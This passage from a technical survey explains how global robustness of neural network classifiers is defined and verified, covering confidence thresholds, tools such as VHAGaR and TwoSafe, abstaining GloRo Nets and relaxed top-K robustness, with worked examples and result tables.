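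They tested it on 817 problems from ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images. The last two columns of this table count the problems that each kind of splitting solved after RaVeN failed. The count for splitting on single neurons is from the better of two versions.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Splitting on differences (SABRE) | Splitting on single neurons |
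|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%, within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem. Splitting on differences was clearly better on four of the five networks but worse on CIFAR-10. On that network, it solved 5 problems at the smallest radius, 1/256, while splitting on single neurons solved 16. But at 3/256 it solved 8, while splitting on single neurons solved 4. SABRE is also incomplete, meaning it may fail to settle a problem even with unlimited time, because splitting on differences never removes the approximation of the individual neurons.

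The image results are also much less global than the property's name suggests. Both inputs must lie in a small box around one chosen image, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 no pixel in that box differs from the chosen image by more than 12/256. Wang and colleagues' limits apply to the whole input domain, so the 9,518 neurons in 2026 are hard to compare with the 5,824 in 2022. The ACAS Xu problems are the closest to a global requirement, because their input regions come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. RaVeN and SABRE solved 109 of those 230 problems, on a network with 305 neurons.

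## Applying the requirement only above a confidence threshold

If the aim is to keep labels fixed, the requirement can apply only to inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. Each of these inputs must keep its label under any change of up to ε, but its scores can change by any amount. Inputs near a decision boundary usually have low confidence, so the threshold exempts them. A score tolerance t also involves a threshold, because it guarantees an input's label only if the input's margin is above 2t.

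In 2024 Athavale and colleagues credited a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on rule-based security classifiers, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, with inspiring this approach. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2024. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen put the threshold on the margin, while Athavale and colleagues put it on softmax confidence. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues added a weaker version, which compares two inputs only if both are above the threshold.

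### The three definitions

With a margin threshold m, the requirement is:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ M(x) \ge m \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state this for one class at a time, so each class can have its own threshold, and they look for the smallest m that works. They also define a targeted version for designers who can tolerate some mistakes but not others. For example, a designer might accept a small change switching the classification from dog to cat, but not from dog to truck.

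The one-sided softmax version replaces the margin with softmax confidence:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

The two-sided version adds the same condition on the changed input:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x') > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

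The 2026 paper calls these "asymmetric" and "symmetric".

In the running example, a change of 0.5 can alter the label only if the input is within 0.5 of 0. Such an input has a margin of at most 0.5, and therefore a softmax confidence of at most $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.622. This is the smallest one-sided κ.

A violation of the two-sided version requires two confident inputs on opposite sides of 0. If they are at most 0.5 apart, at least one is within 0.25 of 0, so its confidence is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.25})$, or about 0.562. This is the smallest two-sided κ. A written requirement should round the one-sided threshold up to 0.623 and the two-sided threshold up to 0.563. The one-sided threshold exempts 10% of the domain by length, compared with 5% for the two-sided threshold.

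A similar halving happens when the network has a score tolerance t. Suppose x has label j, and x′ is within ε of x and has label i. Then

$$M(x) + M(x') \ \le\ \big(f_j(x)-f_i(x)\big) + \big(f_i(x')-f_j(x')\big) \ \le\ 2t$$

because the right-hand side only contains the changes in two scores. The two margins therefore can't both be above t. So a margin threshold of t is enough for a two-sided requirement, whereas a one-sided requirement needs 2t.

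### Whether the smallest threshold is valid

In the running example, every threshold m above the margin bound of 0.5 works, but 0.5 itself fails, so there is no smallest valid m. The input −0.5 has label B and a margin of exactly 0.5, and a permitted change turns it into 0, where the scores tie and the label is A. If the requirement covered only inputs with label A, m = 0.5 would work, because 0 also gets label A. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count a tie at the changed input as a violation, so under their rule 0.5 fails for both classes.

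The same problem arises whenever the scores are continuous, the domain is closed and bounded, and ties count as violations. One of the violating pairs then has the highest margin at its first input. A threshold equal to that margin still applies to the pair, but any higher threshold exempts every violating pair, so there is no smallest valid threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen solve this by adding Δ, the smallest difference that the computer can represent, to the highest margin at which a violation exists. The result is the smallest valid threshold.

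Using the strict inequality M(x) > m instead of M(x) ≥ m would also solve the problem and make 0.5 a valid threshold. Both softmax definitions use the strict inequality, so the unrounded values of 0.622 and 0.562 are valid thresholds.

### Why κ must be above one half

If the scores are continuous, a confidence threshold of 1/2 or more exempts every input on a decision boundary. Inputs of another class lie arbitrarily close to a boundary input, and at those inputs the other class scores at least as high as the boundary input's class. By continuity, the same is true at the boundary input itself, so the two classes tie for the highest score there. They therefore have the same softmax probability p. All the probabilities add up to 1, so 2p is at most 1 and the confidence is at most 1/2.

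With two classes, confidence never falls below 1/2, so any κ below 1/2 exempts nothing and gives the naive requirement again. Even κ = 1/2 is too low, because it exempts only exact ties. On a line from an input with label A to one with label B, B's score first overtakes A's at some point. Inputs just past that point have label B and confidence above 1/2, but inputs with label A lie right next to them. So on a convex domain, a continuous two-class network that meets the one-sided requirement at κ = 1/2 must be constant.

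Above 1/2, the one-sided requirement limits how fast confidence can rise. An input with a differently labelled input within ε of it must have a confidence of at most κ. Moving away from a boundary, confidence therefore can't exceed κ until the distance reaches ε. In a two-class network, the margin has to stay at or below $\ln(\kappa/(1-\kappa))$ over that stretch, so on average it can rise by at most

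$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

per unit of distance. For κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 the limit is about 4.4, and the running example's margin rises at a rate of 1. For κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 the limit is about 2,200, which is a very weak restriction.

### Converting a margin threshold into a softmax threshold

In a network with n classes, a margin of M only determines a range for softmax confidence:

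$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-M}} \ \le\ \mathrm{conf}(x) \ \le\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

An input with confidence above κ has a margin above $\ln(\kappa/(1-\kappa))$. A proof for margin threshold m therefore also proves the one-sided softmax requirement at $\kappa = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, for any number of classes.

Converting a softmax guarantee into a margin guarantee gives a weaker result. An input's confidence is certain to be above κ only if its margin exceeds $\ln((n-1)\kappa/(1-\kappa))$. With ten classes, a proof for a margin threshold of 2.20 gives a softmax guarantee above 0.9, but a proof for a softmax threshold of 0.9 gives a margin guarantee only above 4.39.

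### Choosing between one-sided and two-sided thresholds

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues argued for the two-sided version with an example. A network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels switches the classification to "cat" with 60% confidence. This violates the one-sided requirement at κ = 0.8. But they consider the change acceptable because a system that rejects classifications with confidence below 80% would never act on "cat". If the confidence in "cat" were above 80%, the system would accept it, and the change would violate the two-sided requirement too.

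They prove that the one-sided requirement at κ implies the two-sided one at the same κ and at any higher one. The converse is false, and their counterexample uses the running example's scores with no limit on x. At κ = 0.75, confident inputs lie beyond 1.10 on either side of 0, so two with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart. The two-sided requirement therefore holds at ε = 1.5. The one-sided requirement fails because a change of 1.5 turns 1.1 into −0.4, which has label B with a confidence of about 0.6.

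On a convex domain, a stronger version of their lemma holds. If the one-sided requirement holds at radius ε, the two-sided one holds at radius 2ε with the same κ. This is because the one-sided requirement makes every input above κ locally robust, and by the midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues, two such inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. In the running example, κ = 0.622 is both the smallest one-sided threshold for radius 0.5 and the smallest two-sided threshold for radius 1.

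The two-sided version can hold even when a small change to the input reverses a very confident prediction. Suppose that A's score is 100x when x is positive and x otherwise, while B's score stays at 0. At x = 0.1 the network predicts A with a confidence of 0.99995, but at x = −0.001 it predicts B with a confidence of about 0.5. The smallest κ that satisfies the two-sided version at ε = 0.5 is only about 0.621, because confidence in B rises slowly as x falls below 0. The smallest κ that satisfies the one-sided version is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic would round it to 1.

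Whether this matters depends on what the system does with uncertain answers. Suppose it acts only on answers with a confidence above κ and abstains on the rest, sending them to a person. Under the two-sided requirement, a small change can turn an accepted answer into a rejected one, but never into a different accepted answer. The one-sided requirement also guarantees that the rejected answer keeps the original class, but this is useful only if the person reviewing it sees that class. Under either requirement, an attacker can still cause rejections by lowering confidence below κ.

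A system that acts on every answer needs the one-sided requirement. Under the two-sided one, a small change to the input could turn a confident "dog" into an uncertain "cat", and the system would act on the new answer. For a system that rejects uncertain answers, the two-sided requirement is usually enough, as long as its rejection threshold is at least as high as the κ in the proof.

### Finding the smallest margin threshold

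Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the smallest valid margin threshold with a tool called VHAGaR. Searching directly for a threshold that works for all inputs is hard for standard optimisation software, so VHAGaR searches for the highest margin at which a permitted change can still alter the label. This search requires only one pair of inputs, and its result differs from the smallest valid threshold by only Δ.

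VHAGaR formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It encodes the network twice, once for x and once for x′, and gives each ReLU neuron in each copy a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. As the search runs, each violating pair the optimiser finds gives a lower bound on the threshold, and each proof that no violation exists above some margin gives an upper bound.

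In the running example, the pair with margins 0.3 and −0.1 shows that the threshold can't be below 0.3. A proof that no input with a margin above 0.8 can change label would then place the threshold between 0.3 and 0.8. The user can stop at any time and keep the current bounds. With enough time, the bounds meet, at 0.5 in this example.

Two additions make the search faster. The first uses relations between the copies. For example, if the permitted change blackens one pixel, neurons that receive nothing from that pixel have the same value in both copies, so the optimiser needs only one on-off variable for each of them. The second is an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins. It adjusts the inputs to increase their margins while looking for changes that still alter their labels, which quickly gives a good lower bound. On one MNIST network with 540 neurons, the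 upper and lower bounds met within 72 seconds with both additions, while the plain formulation left a large gap after ten minutes.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen mainly compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier that succeeded Reluplex. They extended Marabou with a binary search over thresholds. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These figures appear to be in percentage points of the largest margin the network can reach, as in the paper's tables. In every MNIST test, Marabou's upper bound was above 100%, so the thresholds it proved were higher than any input's margin.

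On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from testing 70,000 dataset images, so testing only dataset images can make a network look robust at margins where violations exist.

The following results are for changes of up to ε to each pixel of an MNIST image. The last two columns are percentages of the largest margin the network can reach, averaged over classes. The fully connected network had adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data.

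| Network | Neurons | ε (L∞) | Smallest valid threshold | Highest margin of a dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| Smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| Smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| Larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |

At ε = 0.1, the threshold is on average higher than the margin of the most confident dataset image. The guarantee is correct, but it applies mostly to inputs unlike any image in the dataset. At ε = 0.05, it covers some dataset images on the fully connected network and the larger convolutional one. For the smaller convolutional network, the bounds were still too far apart at the three-hour limit to tell whether it covers any.

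Across all the changes tested, the upper bound on the threshold averaged 0.9 times the highest margin in the dataset, with a range from 0.02 to 3.1. Without rotations and shifts, the average was 0.69.

The percentages also correspond to very different raw margins, because networks scale their scores differently. The 57% threshold on the fully connected network is a margin of about 1.9, while the 25% threshold on the larger convolutional network is a margin of about 37.

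### Proving a softmax threshold with a doubled network

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 method also uses self-composition. For a given ε and κ, Marabou searches two copies of the network for a pair of close inputs that get different labels, with the first classified at a confidence above κ. To find the smallest κ for which no such pair exists, they start at 0.5, try 0.75 if that fails, and keep halving the interval until they know the threshold to the nearest 0.05.

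Marabou can only handle functions made of straight pieces, and softmax is curved. Athavale and colleagues therefore replace the confidence with the lowest value that the margin allows, $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-M})$, and approximate that curve with 35 straight segments. If δ is the largest error of the segments, the true confidence can exceed the approximation by at most

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2\delta$$

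The fraction is the widest gap between the two ends of the confidence range above, which occurs when $M = \tfrac12 \ln(n-1)$. With ten classes, this margin is 1.10. The true confidence can then be anywhere from 0.25 to nearly 0.75, and the method assumes 0.25.

To certify a network above confidence κ, the method has to prove the requirement for the approximated network above κ minus the approximation error. The soundness theorem also assumes an approximated confidence above 1/2, so κ must be at least 1/2 plus the error if the error bound alone has to ensure this. The last column of this table uses δ = 0.005, the value in their implementation.

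| Classes | Error bound | Lowest κ that the theorem can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 2δ | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.17 + 2δ | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 + 2δ | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.50 + 2δ | None, since it would be above 1 |

Athavale and colleagues (2026) describe this error as growing linearly and put it at up to 0.40 for five classes. The 2024 formula doesn't support either statement. It gives about 0.34 for five classes with δ = 0.005, and the fraction levels off towards 1 as the number of classes grows.

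The bound is also much too cautious at high confidence. If the true confidence is p, the approximation before the segment error is at least

$$\frac{p}{p+(n-1)(1-p)}$$

With ten classes and p = 0.99, this is about 0.92, so the loss is 0.07 rather than 0.5. A theorem using this κ-dependent loss could certify ten-class networks at high thresholds, although Marabou would still have to complete the proof.

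The effect is visible in a network with three outputs trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, Marabou proved in nearly three hours that the network meets the fairness requirement above a confidence of 0.999. It also found a counterexample with a true confidence of 0.969. The method can't decide whether the requirement holds for thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

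The most informative robustness result is for a two-class network trained on the German Credit dataset to rate people as good or bad credit risks. Athavale and colleagues varied ε from 0.001 to 1.0 and the confidence threshold κ from 0.5 to 0.9. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. The binary search gave a threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds.

The paper concludes that this network is robust "for all input distances" when its confidence is at least 0.75. If that is literally true, the guarantee covers no inputs. Once ε is large enough to connect any two inputs, a single input above the threshold would require every other input to have the same label. The counterexamples below 0.7 show that the network uses both labels, so no input can have a confidence above 0.75. The same follows from the tests at ε = 1.0 if no feature has a range wider than 1.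 The paper acknowledges that a confidence threshold can make low-confidence networks "vacuously safe", but treats this as a separate problem of calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

There is a related doubt about the networks for two other datasets, one predicting income from census data and the other predicting whether law students pass the bar exam. The paper reports that both networks are robust above a confidence of 0.5. Since each has two outputs, if this holds at every threshold above 0.5, each must assign the same class to all inputs, or at least to all inputs with the same categorical features. Their accuracies of 0.77 and 0.94 don't rule this out, because a constant classifier can be that accurate when one class is common enough.

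### Following both inputs at once with TwoSafe

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues replaced the doubled network in Marabou with their own tool, TwoSafe. It represents a set of possible values as a zonotope, which consists of a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by an unknown factor between −1 and 1. In the running example with ε = 0.5, the two inputs and their difference are:

$$x = 4.75a + 0.25b, \qquad x' = 4.75a + 0.25b', \qquad x - x' = 0.25(b-b')$$

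The shared factor a sets an approximate position, and b and b′ move each input up to 0.25 away from it. Together they produce exactly the pairs of inputs in the domain that are within 0.5 of each other.

Simpler encodings of the two inputs fail. If the inputs share every factor, they are always equal, so TwoSafe would miss violations. If they share none, the calculation loses the information that they are close. If only x′ gets an extra factor, x′ can leave the domain, and TwoSafe may report a violation at an input that can't occur.

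TwoSafe follows both inputs and their difference through the network layer by layer, approximating any ReLU neuron that might be either active or inactive. It then checks whether any values of the factors would give a violation. It approximates the condition that confidence is above κ by requiring a margin of at least $\ln(\kappa/(1-\kappa))$. Every input with confidence above κ has such a margin, so the proofs are valid. With more than two classes, some inputs with lower confidence also have it, so TwoSafe may fail to prove a softmax requirement that holds. A successful proof covers every input with at least that margin, including those with lower confidence.

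In the running example, A's lead over B is x. A one-sided violation with the first input on A's side requires

$$4.75a + 0.25b \ge m, \qquad 4.75a + 0.25b' \le 0$$

Subtracting gives 0.25(b − b′) ≥ m. The left side is at most 0.5, so no solution exists when m is above 0.5. In the two-sided version, x′ must be at most −m, so 0.25(b − b′) must be at least 2m, which is impossible when m is above 0.25. These are the same limits as before, and the other side is symmetric.

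On a larger network, the approximation may be too coarse to settle the question. TwoSafe then divides the problem into smaller ones by splitting the range of a factor. In the running example, splitting the factor a at 0 gives one case with inputs from −5 to 0.25 and another with inputs from −0.25 to 5, and each violating pair appears in at least one of them. Splitting the domain itself would be unsafe. If the domain were cut at 0 and a verifier compared only inputs from the same half, it would find no violation, because every violating pair has an input on each side.

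Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory:

- Law, the bar exam network from 2024, with 4 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 2 classes.
- LHC, which classifies particles at CERN, with 16 inputs, 80 hidden neurons and 5 classes.
- ACAS Xu, with 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 5 classes.
- HAR, which recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings, with 500 hidden neurons and 6 classes.

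The times in this table are for completed proofs, except where it gives a counterexample.

| Network | ε | κ | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Out of time | Out of time |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Out of time | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s |
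| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Out of time | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.4 s | 10 to 12 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 6.3 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Out of time |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Out of time | Out of time |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Out of time | 11 s |
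| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

The 2024 tool, extended to two-sided thresholds for this comparison, completed proofs only for Law. On LHC and ACAS Xu it either ran out of time or reported false counterexamples, and on HAR it ran out of memory every time.

The two-sided requirement was provable in three cases where TwoSafe found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the one-sided requirement: LHC at κ = 0.8, ACAS Xu at κ = 0.6, and HAR at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9. The one-sided requirement may still hold in these cases.

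On LHC and HAR, one-sided proofs were faster than two-sided proofs whenever both succeeded. Since these domains are convex, each one-sided proof also establishes the two-sided requirement at twice the radius. A user who wants the two-sided guarantee on similar networks could therefore try the one-sided proof first.

The counterexample on HAR is a pair of inputs at most 0.01 apart, with different labels and both with confidence above 0.6. The paper lists the one-sided requirement at ε = 0.01 as undecided, but this pair violates it too. By the midpoint argument, the one-sided requirement fails even at ε = 0.005, so the largest radius at which it holds for κ = 0.6 lies between 0.001 and 0.005.

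The HAR network has more neurons than ACAS Xu but was much easier to verify. TwoSafe completed all the HAR proofs without splitting, while the two-sided proofs on ACAS Xu took between 2,838 splits at κ = 0.99 and 168,798 at κ = 0.6. The HAR network has fewer layers, and its training penalised large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The results therefore don't show that TwoSafe can handle any network with 500 neurons.

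The ACAS Xu proofs may hold only because no input reaches the threshold. TwoSafe's quick check for inputs that reach it found some for every network except ACAS Xu. The proofs also cover only part of the aircraft states the network can receive. After scaling, two of the five inputs vary by 0.05 and one by 0.08.

For the other networks, the main limitation is the small radius. On LHC, ε = 0.001 is a thousandth of each input's range, and the proof at κ = 0.9 shows only that no input with a margin of 2.2 or more lies within that distance of a differently labelled input. On HAR, the largest radius with a proof is 0.01, or 1/200 of each sensor's range, and the proof needs a threshold of 0.99 for the one-sided requirement or 0.9 for the two-sided one.

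## Letting the classifier abstain near its decision boundaries

A system that rejects uncertain answers usually does so outside the classifier. Leino and colleagues make rejection one of the classifier's own outputs. Their classifier, written G here, either names a class or returns ⊥, which means that it names none. The requirement is that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different classes:

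$$\forall x, x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ G(x) = G(x')\ \text{ or }\ G(x) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ G(x') = \bot$$

Like the two-sided confidence threshold, this restricts a pair only when the classifier gives a usable answer for both inputs.

The chain argument no longer forces G to be constant. A may be next to ⊥, and ⊥ may be next to B, so a chain of small steps can lead from A to B through ⊥. But no single step can go from A to B, so the region where G abstains must be wider than one step.

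In the running example, the classifier meets the requirement by abstaining for |x| up to 0.25, which is 5% of the domain. The closest inputs with labels A and B are then slightly more than 0.5 apart. If it abstained only for |x| up to 0.2, the inputs −0.22 and 0.22 would violate the requirement, because they are 0.44 apart and have different labels.

A classifier that always returns ⊥ also meets the definition for any ε. Leino and colleagues point this out and rely on training to keep abstention rare.

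### Computing the ⊥ score

Leino and colleagues build G from an ordinary network F by adding a score for ⊥. They call the result a GloRo ("globally robust") Net. The construction needs a radius r at which to certify individual inputs.

The first step is to find a Lipschitz constant $K_i$ for each class score. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of the matrix's spectral norm, and a ReLU can't increase it at all. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms therefore gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. This constant depends only on the weights, so we can calculate it once after training and use it for every later input.

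The second step is to run the network on x and find the winning class j. The ⊥ score is the highest score that any rival could reach if the rival rose as far as possible within r and class j fell as far as possible:

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq j}\ \big\{ f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,r \big\}$$

The formula adds class j's loss, $K_j r$, to the rival's score instead of subtracting it from class j's, so that the network can compare the ⊥ score with class j's actual score. If $f_\bot(x)$ is at least $f_j(x)$, the classifier returns ⊥. Otherwise it returns j.

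In the running example, A's constant is 1 and B's is 0, so the bonus is r. With r = 0.25, the scores are:

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Score of ⊥ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | ⊥ |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | ⊥ |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | −1.75 | B |

Adding the two constants can be far too cautious, like the 2t rule for score tolerances. Leino and colleagues therefore give a tighter version that replaces $K_i + K_j$ with a Lipschitz constant for the difference $f_j - f_i$. Both versions give the same result in the running example.

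The construction works for any distance in which the classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues use L2 because multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound in L∞. The distance networks of Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem because each of their scores has a constant of 1 in L∞.

### Why certifying half the radius is enough

The proof has two parts. The first shows that if G assigns a class to x, then the underlying network F assigns the same class to every point within r of x.

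Suppose G names class j at x, so $f_\bot(x) < f_j(x)$. Let x′ be any input within r of x, and let i be any other class. Then

$$f_i(x') \ \le\ f_i(x) + K_i r \ \le\ f_\bot(x) - K_j r \ <\ f_j(x) - K_j r \ \le\ f_j(x')$$

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz constants. The second uses the definition of the ⊥ score, and the third holds because G did not abstain. Class j therefore scores higher than every other class at x′.

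The second part shows that certifying individual inputs at r = ε/2 makes G meet the global requirement at ε. If two inputs are within ε of each other and G abstains on either, the pair meets the requirement. If G instead assigns a class to both, consider their midpoint, which is within ε/2 of each. By the first part, F's class at the midpoint matches G's class at each input, so G assigns both inputs the same class.

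The midpoint does not have to be a possible input. The midpoint of two 8-bit images, for example, may have pixel values that are not whole numbers. The proof only requires that the network can compute scores at the midpoint and that the Lipschitz constants are valid there, which they are if they hold for all real-valued vectors.

Papers usually report r, which has to be doubled to get ε. For example, a network that certifies inputs at r = 1.58 and abstains on all others meets the global requirement at ε = 3.16.

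### Training the network not to abstain

The construction is useless on an ordinary network. Leino and colleagues applied it to normally trained networks on three image datasets, and on each one 0.0% of test images were both correctly classified and certified. The networks' Lipschitz constants were so large that the ⊥ score was the highest.

Training can fix this because ⊥ is just another output. Leino and colleagues train the network as an ordinary classifier with one extra class that is never the right answer. The loss penalises the network on an image unless it predicts the correct label and certifies that prediction. To reduce the penalty, training has to increase margins or lower the Lipschitz constants. A second version of the loss has one term for accuracy and another for the difference between the outputs with and without the ⊥ score, so a developer can set the balance between the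 two.

On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the computed constant to 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of a normally trained network. The true constant is at least 11.0, because a search found inputs between which the output changes at that rate. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise the share of images classified correctly and certified from 58% to 64%. The network therefore abstains on some images only because the computed constant is too high.

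One constant for the whole domain can be enough in principle, even though a network can be steep in one place and flat in another. Leino and colleagues prove that if constants calculated separately around each point can certify a finite set of points, then some other function gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with a single constant. Its score grows at a steady rate with distance from a boundary drawn between the classes. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

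Later methods mostly change the loss. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes two. EMMA enforces a large margin mainly against the rival class that is close to winning. The loss for the BRONet network puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, so that training concentrates on the others. More data also helps. Adding artificially generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and one study of CIFAR-10 found a gain of about 5% each time the training set doubled.

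The construction doesn't work on some kinds of networks. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Verified-robust accuracy

Verified-robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at radius r. Every abstention counts as a failure, so a classifier that always abstains has a VRA of 0%. The global guarantee holds for all inputs without any testing, and VRA measures how often the classifier also gives a correct answer under that guarantee.

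A constant classifier is harder to detect from VRA. If a network gives every input the same scores, its Lipschitz constants are 0 and it never abstains, so its VRA equals the share of test inputs in the class it predicts. Reports of VRA should therefore include the share of test inputs in the most common class.

These are the 2021 results of Leino and colleagues. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The attack column gives the share of images that the underlying network still classified correctly after an attack at that radius. The last column gives the better result from two earlier methods whose guarantees also have no probability of error.

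| Dataset | L2 radius r | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy under attack | VRA | Earlier VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The second row shows that abstention can withhold many correct answers. The underlying network classified 97.0% of the images correctly, but the classifier abstained on 34.2% of the test set even though the class was right. This 34.2% consists of 15.1% on which an attack succeeded and 19.1% on which the attack failed but the network could not rule out a successful one.

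The check itself is fast. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds and about 42 minutes for the two earlier methods.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites 78.1% as the best VRA on CIFAR-10 at 0.141, from a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues. That is about 20 points above the 2021 result and slightly above the accuracy the 2021 network reached without abstaining.

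### Permitting confusion between related classes

Sometimes naming two possible classes is more useful than abstaining. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give the examples of a leopard that a network understandably mistakes for a jaguar and a satellite image that shows both a highway and a pasture, where either label is reasonable. In such cases, they let the classifier return a set of classes and require the set to stay the same when the input changes slightly.

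Suppose a network gives an image the scores leopard 5.0, jaguar 4.8 and truck 1.0, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most 1 within r. The network can't certify "leopard", because jaguar's score might overtake leopard's. But it can certify the set {leopard, jaguar}, because truck's score is 3.8 below even the lower of the two.

Leino and Fredrikson accept an input if its top k classes are stable for at least one k up to a chosen limit K (not a Lipschitz constant here). They call this relaxed top-K robustness. Requiring the top two classes to be stable for every input would not be a relaxation, because it would reject an input with scores 5.0, 1.2 and 1.0, where the top class is stable but the second could change.

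For each k, the network calculates the smallest lead that any of the top k classes has over any class outside the top k, after subtracting the largest possible change in the difference between their scores. In the leopard example, this is 5.0 − 4.8 − 1 = −0.8 for k = 1 and 4.8 − 1.0 − 1 = 2.8 for k = 2. The ⊥ score is the highest class score minus the largest of these leads, or 5.0 − 2.8 = 2.2. The network does not abstain because this is below the highest class score of 5.0.

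The formula in the paper is weaker than this construction because it lets k depend on the changed input. Suppose the classifier ranks leopard first, jaguar second and truck third. One small change to the input swaps leopard and jaguar, and another swaps jaguar and truck. The first preserves the top two classes and the second preserves the top one, so the formula allows both. But neither {leopard} nor {leopard, jaguar} is stable under both changes. A written requirement should fix k before considering any changes, as the construction does, because this is what makes the construction sound.

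The second relaxation, affinity robustness, also restricts which classes may appear together. The designer lists groups of classes, and the network may return several classes only if one group contains them all. CIFAR-100, for example, sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related classes. Affinity robustness resembles the targeted requirement of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, which also treats some mistakes as worse than others.

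Leino and Fredrikson report that both relaxations reduced abstentions and raised certified accuracy on three datasets with many similar or overlapping classes. They also used affinity groups to certify a safety property of an ACAS Xu network in one run of the network, whereas earlier methods needed hours.

Both relaxations are defined for single inputs, but the midpoint argument makes them global by constraining every pair of nearby accepted inputs. Suppose the network certifies sets at radius ε/2 and accepts two inputs within ε of each other. Both certified sets must be top-k sets of the midpoint, possibly for different values of k. Top-k sets of the same input are nested, so one certified set contains the other. A small change to the input can therefore turn {leopard} into {leopard, jaguar}, but not into {jaguar} or {truck}.

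Two small changes can still turn {leopard} into {jaguar} by way of {leopard, jaguar}, without any abstention. A series of small changes can move an accepted answer from one affinity group to another through classes the groups share, but if the groups don't overlap, the answer must pass through ⊥ on the way.

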